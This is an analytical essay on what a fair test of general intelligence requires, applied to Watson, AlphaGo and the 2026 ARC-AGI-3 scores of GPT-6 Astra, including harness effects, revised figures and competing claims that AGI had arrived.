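A fair test must limit data, computing and attempts because more of any of them can make up for a lack of general ability. A system with a 20% chance of solving a puzzle has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Legg and Hutter argue that needing less computing doesn't make a system more intelligent. If a rat could learn and solve problems like a person, they say, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. That is a good reason to report computing use separately from the score, but some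 limit is still needed to stop a program from trying every possible answer.

The people in the comparison should get the same instructions, tools and number of attempts as the machine. Otherwise the difference in scores may come only from the difference in conditions, as in the study of diagnoses.

The same trained system should attempt all the tasks. It may learn during the test, as a person would, but its engineers should not retrain it or write new software for each task. Without this rule, DeepMind could have entered AlphaZero's separately trained chess, Go and shogi players as one system with three skills.

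The test should also include small changes to each task. KataGo, for example, kept losing to variations of the same trap. Some changes should alter the right answer, as changing a single word does in a Winograd question. If the right answer always stayed the same, a system that ignored every change would look robust.

Finally, someone with no stake in the result should run and grade the test. Burnell and colleagues, who work for a company that builds AI systems, want a third party to check the tasks and the results.

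Watson's and AlphaGo's matches met only some of these requirements:

| Requirement | Watson on *Jeopardy!* | AlphaGo against Lee Sedol |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks new to system and developers | Partly: new clues, but a familiar game | Partly: new positions, but a familiar game |
| Broad range, fixed in advance | Many subjects, but one kind of question | No, one game |
| Limits on data, computing and attempts | One answer per clue, but no limit on preparation | A clock during play, but no limit on preparation |
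| Same conditions for people | Partly: same clues, but an electronic signal for the buzzer | Largely: same board, rules and clock |
| Transfer without rebuilding | Not tested in the match, but 51% on TREC questions before adaptation | No, it could only play Go |
| Success after small changes | Not tested | Not tested |
| Independent scoring | Yes for the match, but IBM ran the TREC test itself | Yes |

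The matches best met the requirements for fairness to the players, which the organisers needed. They were weakest on breadth and transfer, the requirements that matter most for general intelligence. Watson did slightly better than AlphaGo overall, mainly because of a test that few people watched.

### Where the requirements conflict

Keeping the tasks secret makes it harder for outside researchers to check whether they require the ability they are supposed to measure. Companies also usually run their models on their own computers, so they may receive the questions as soon as the test begins. The organisers could publish each set of tasks after using it once. But they would have to keep writing new tasks and trying them on people, and a later set might be harder or easier than the first.

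Equal conditions are hard to define for a person and a machine. Burnell and colleagues point out that a test of historical knowledge no longer measures a model's memory if the model can search the internet. But if the organisers take away its tools, they are testing something few customers use. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, tools included, but accept the awkward consequence that a model's intelligence would then depend on the software around it (the harness), as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. The organisers could reduce the problem by having developers submit one harness for all the tasks before seeing any of them.

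A test that limits experience can also conflict with one that measures useful work. A machine that needed 1,000 examples to learn each new job, but could eventually do any job, would do well on Nilsson's test and badly on Chollet's. No scoring rule can settle which test is right, so a fair test should report both what the machine can do and how much experience it needed.

Tasks with one right answer are the easiest to mark independently, but machines can practise them with automatic feedback, so a test made only of such tasks would favour machines. Roitblat asks whether Venice should build flood barriers, raise its buildings, or put its effort into reducing carbon emissions. Nobody knows the right answer, and it might take decades to find out whether a decision was good. People often face smaller problems of this kind, such as deciding which complaints a company should deal with first. A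 panel of experts could mark the answers, but the experts might disagree with one another as much as with the machine.

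## Did the ARC-AGI-3 scores of 2026 meet that standard?

ARC-AGI-3 is a good test case for these requirements because its designers set out to meet several of them and its scores featured in the claims that AGI had arrived. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes hundreds of handmade, turn-based games. Anyone can play 25 of them online, but ARC Prize tests companies' models on a semi-private set.

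When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By the end of July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.16%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize ran both tests itself.

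Scores depend on how many actions a player takes compared with a human baseline, so a player who takes unnecessary actions can lose marks even if she wins every game. People can solve every environment, but an ordinary person would not necessarily score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

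ARC Prize changed the scoring in April. Until then, the baseline on each level was the second-best human player, so one unusually efficient run could set the standard. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline is now the median player, and that a poor result on one level now lowers the overall score less. Both changes make high scores easier to get, but they explain little of the rise, because most of it came between July and September.

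### What could Astra remember between moves?

The Standard harness is the same for every company's model, and it carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next. When the conversation gets too long, it uses compaction, which means that it summarises the conversation and continues from the summary. ARC Prize published the results at several levels of reasoning effort:

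| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

More reasoning made the runs cheaper because Astra then needed fewer actions, and ARC Prize had to pay for fewer requests.

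Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the two scores came from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own launch coverage made this comparison. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, the one used for Sol's 7.8%.

OpenAI had also tested Sol in July with both memory features switched on, and its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Astra's lead over Sol is therefore about 55 points with the Standard harness and about 62 points with the memory features, although the second comparison mixes two sets of games. Astra was a large advance over Sol in both comparisons, but its score was nearly perfect only with the memory features.

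The case for the Standard harness is that a simple harness makes a model's weaknesses easier to see and comparisons between companies fairer. If every company used its own software, nobody could tell how much of the score came from the model.

OpenAI replied that the official harness had made Sol look worse than it was. The harness discarded Sol's reasoning after each move, and once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, it dropped the oldest moves too. Sol could see its recent moves and a few brief notes, but not the reasoning behind those moves. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and customers use them that way.

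The adapter seems the fairer condition for comparing a machine with people, since the human testers kept their memories, but the Standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* calls the adapter inaccessible to rival developers, but according to The Next Web it relies on documented features that any developer can use. Rivals would presumably still need equivalent features for their own models.

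Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when reasoning effort was set to "none", which complicates OpenAI's explanation. That run should have produced little private reasoning to preserve, so a fuller record of the game may have helped more than the preserved thoughts did.

Other harnesses do much more than preserve memory. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes one that let Claude Opus 5 search a log of its moves and write its own programs. The model wrote 734 scripts across 25 games and scored 99.95%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists three systems that reached 99 to 100% in July, before Astra's release. One of them, which cost only $400 to run, built a working model of each game in Python, checked it, and used it to plan.

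The developers on that leaderboard reported their own scores on the public games, which they could study while writing their harnesses. Some of the intelligence behind those scores may be the developers' own, which is Roitblat's complaint about benchmarks in general. Astra's result is better evidence because ARC Prize tested it on games outside the public set, with a harness that wasn't designed to solve them. Astra also worked out the rules of the games as logical statements and invented a shorthand for tracking what was happening, which is much of what the developers had built their harnesses to do.

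### Fewer moves and changing figures

With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels it completed, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. This may be the most impressive result, because Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people did, while AlphaGo needed millions of games to learn Go.

The count of actions leaves out everything Astra learned before the test, which Chollet's measure of efficiency would include. It also leaves out the computation used for each move. According to the notes on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run appear there, but ARC Prize shows both of Astra's headline runs, which cost more.

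OpenAI also changed the score it reported. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) reports that a draft for journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, while the live announcement gave 99.99%. The change may be innocent, since ARC Prize's table lists 98.6% as the adapter result at maximum effort and 99.9% as the result at high effort. According to a disclaimer on the announcement, the scores are the best at any effort. Choosing the best of several runs inflates a score slightly, and here it added just over one point, far less than the 37-point difference between the harnesses.

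Changes to scores on other tests were more awkward. Archived copies show that Astra's hallucination rate (how often it stated false things as fact) went from 4.2% to 2% on the day of the launch, and OpenAI later restored the 4.2%. A rival model's score on a mathematics test fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford University, suspected "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions to get the highest score. OpenAI said that it had been correcting the numbers, and some of its changes did favour competitors. Vincent Sunn Chen, who works on benchmarks at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by late changes but wanted companies to say what had changed and why.

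### Who said that AGI had arrived?

Greg Brockman's remarks at the launch were more guarded than "Welcome to the AGI era" suggests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He also said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Fortune (2026) reports that he had once expected AGI to arrive in one big moment but now thought it had come in bits and pieces.

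When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer had any contractual effect, though it once did in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. According to Siegler, who quotes a report in The New Stack, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and "a mission concept or spiritual concept". OpenAI's official account didn't use the term (The Next Web, 2026).

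Three days later Jensen Huang wrote, "AGI has arrived." He said that OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Huang had deleted an earlier post that put the number at 300,000. Huang had already declared AGI once that year, and TechSpot (2026) thought that both times he sounded like a man trying to sell chips. He gave no evidence for the claim, and his interest in selling chips is a reason to want some, though it doesn't make him wrong.

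Gary Marcus made that objection within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes him as saying Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Forrester agrees that Huang's claim sounded like marketing, but accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he had helped develop a definition of AGI and then argued from a bet's ten requirements, several of which look more like superintelligence.

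If Marcus set those ten requirements before Astra appeared, he didn't change them in response to a machine's success, though they may still be too demanding. His complaint about Huang holds either way, because someone can demand a definition without having a good one.

Other academics had argued for a conclusion closer to Huang's. In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks maintained that current AI systems already have general intelligence. Their claim is about current systems as a group, so a lower ARC-AGI-3 score for Astra would not refute it. It depends mostly on how much breadth and reliability we require, which people can disagree about even when they agree about every test result.

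ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers every skill that a human can acquire. Its president, Greg Kamradt, called Astra the best model it had tested and "a meaningful step change", but repeated that a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI. The benchmark's games are small and deterministic, so the same action in the same position always has the same result, which is rarely true of tasks in a job.

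ARC Prize had said the same when it launched the test, at a time when every leading model scored below 1%, so enthusiasts would have a weak case for calling this moving the goalposts too. Its definition also implies that some result would satisfy it, since the series should end when nobody can find new tasks that people learn easily and machines don't.

### A high score from a model that can do nothing else

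In September 2026 the technology company Cognizant reported a result that makes every ARC score harder to interpret. Its *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* describes a neural network with 75 million parameters, far fewer than leading language models have. It was trained only on ARC puzzles and solved about 76% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1, with two guesses per task. Training it and producing the answers took a little over four hours on one chip.

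The network can't read sentences because its vocabulary contains only the ten colours and four markers for the layout of the grids. The researchers labelled every square with its row and column, and added recoloured, rotated or enlarged copies of the training puzzles. They also had the network predict four squares at a time instead of one, which raised its score from about 70% to 76%. For each test puzzle, the system tried several rotated or recoloured versions, discarded answers that broke an obvious pattern in the examples, and ranked the rest.

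The training data included the worked examples from the evaluation tasks and many altered copies of them, but not the answers to the test grids. A person sees the worked examples only when she starts the puzzle.

A high score is evidence of general intelligence only when a specialist system would be unlikely to get it. A specialist system scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 with four hours of computing on one chip, so we can't tell from that score alone whether a system is a broadly capable language model or a specialist. Deep Blue's chess raised the same problem.

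By Chollet's formula, the small network might still deserve more credit for each puzzle than a language model with the same score, because it had far less experience to draw on. But the formula averages over a range of tasks, and this network handles only one kind of puzzle. Even within that kind, it did poorly when the rules were harder. On ARC-AGI-2, which uses the same kind of grids, one network scored about 17% and a group of eight scored about 22%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two untrained members of the public solved each task in that test.

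Other small models have done worse on ARC-AGI-2. The community leaderboard lists 7.8% for one with 7 million parameters and 2.0% for one with 27 million. In late November 2026 it listed no comparable small specialist model for ARC-AGI-3. That is mildly encouraging for ARC-AGI-3, but the test had been out for only eight months, whereas ARC-AGI-1 had been public for seven years when Cognizant published its result.

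Astra is not a specialist of this kind, because the same model also drafts contracts and writes software. The remaining worry is that OpenAI may also have trained it on many similar games, which its broad ability in other areas doesn't rule out.

### Astra against the requirements

| Requirement | Astra on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|
| Tasks new to system and developers | Unknown: the test games were outside the public set, but OpenAI could study 25 public ones and may have trained on similar games |
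| Broad range, fixed in advance | Partly met: many different games, chosen beforehand, but all small and turn-based |
| Limits on data, computing and attempts | Partly met: extra actions lower the score, but training had no limit and the runs cost $19,000 to $26,000 |
| Same conditions for people | Partly met: neither had instructions, but Astra received each screen as text, and only the adapter gave it a memory closer to a person's |
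| Transfer without rebuilding | Met within the test: one trained model played every game |
| Success after small changes | Unknown: finding out would take a deliberate search for weaknesses, like the one that exposed KataGo |
| Independent scoring | Met: ARC Prize ran both tests, although Astra ran on its maker's service |

The most important unknown is whether the games were new to Astra. ARC Prize had already tested earlier OpenAI models on the semi-private set, so the games had probably passed through the company's computers before Astra's test. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI kept the games or trained on them, and the earlier tests are not evidence that it did.

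Results on other tests could show whether the ability behind Astra's score is useful elsewhere. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its Intelligence Index, the same as Sol, although Astra had scored eight times as high on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games with the same harness. Astra did worse than Sol on a test of workplace tasks and better on a measure of hallucination. The equal index scores give sceptics some evidence that Astra was no better in general, but that evidence is weak because Artificial Analysis replaced the index with a harder version the next day.

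A new set of unfamiliar tasks would be more informative. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), a summary of an interview with ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop, mentions plans for a new version every year up to a fifth. In late November the community leaderboard still covered only the first three. When the fourth appears, ARC Prize could run Astra on it unchanged, with the same two harnesses. If Astra's score fell as steeply as the small network's did between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, Astra had probably learned mainly how to play ARC-AGI-3. A high score would be much harder to attribute to practice, because OpenAI finished training Astra before anyone outside ARC Prize could have seen the new tasks.
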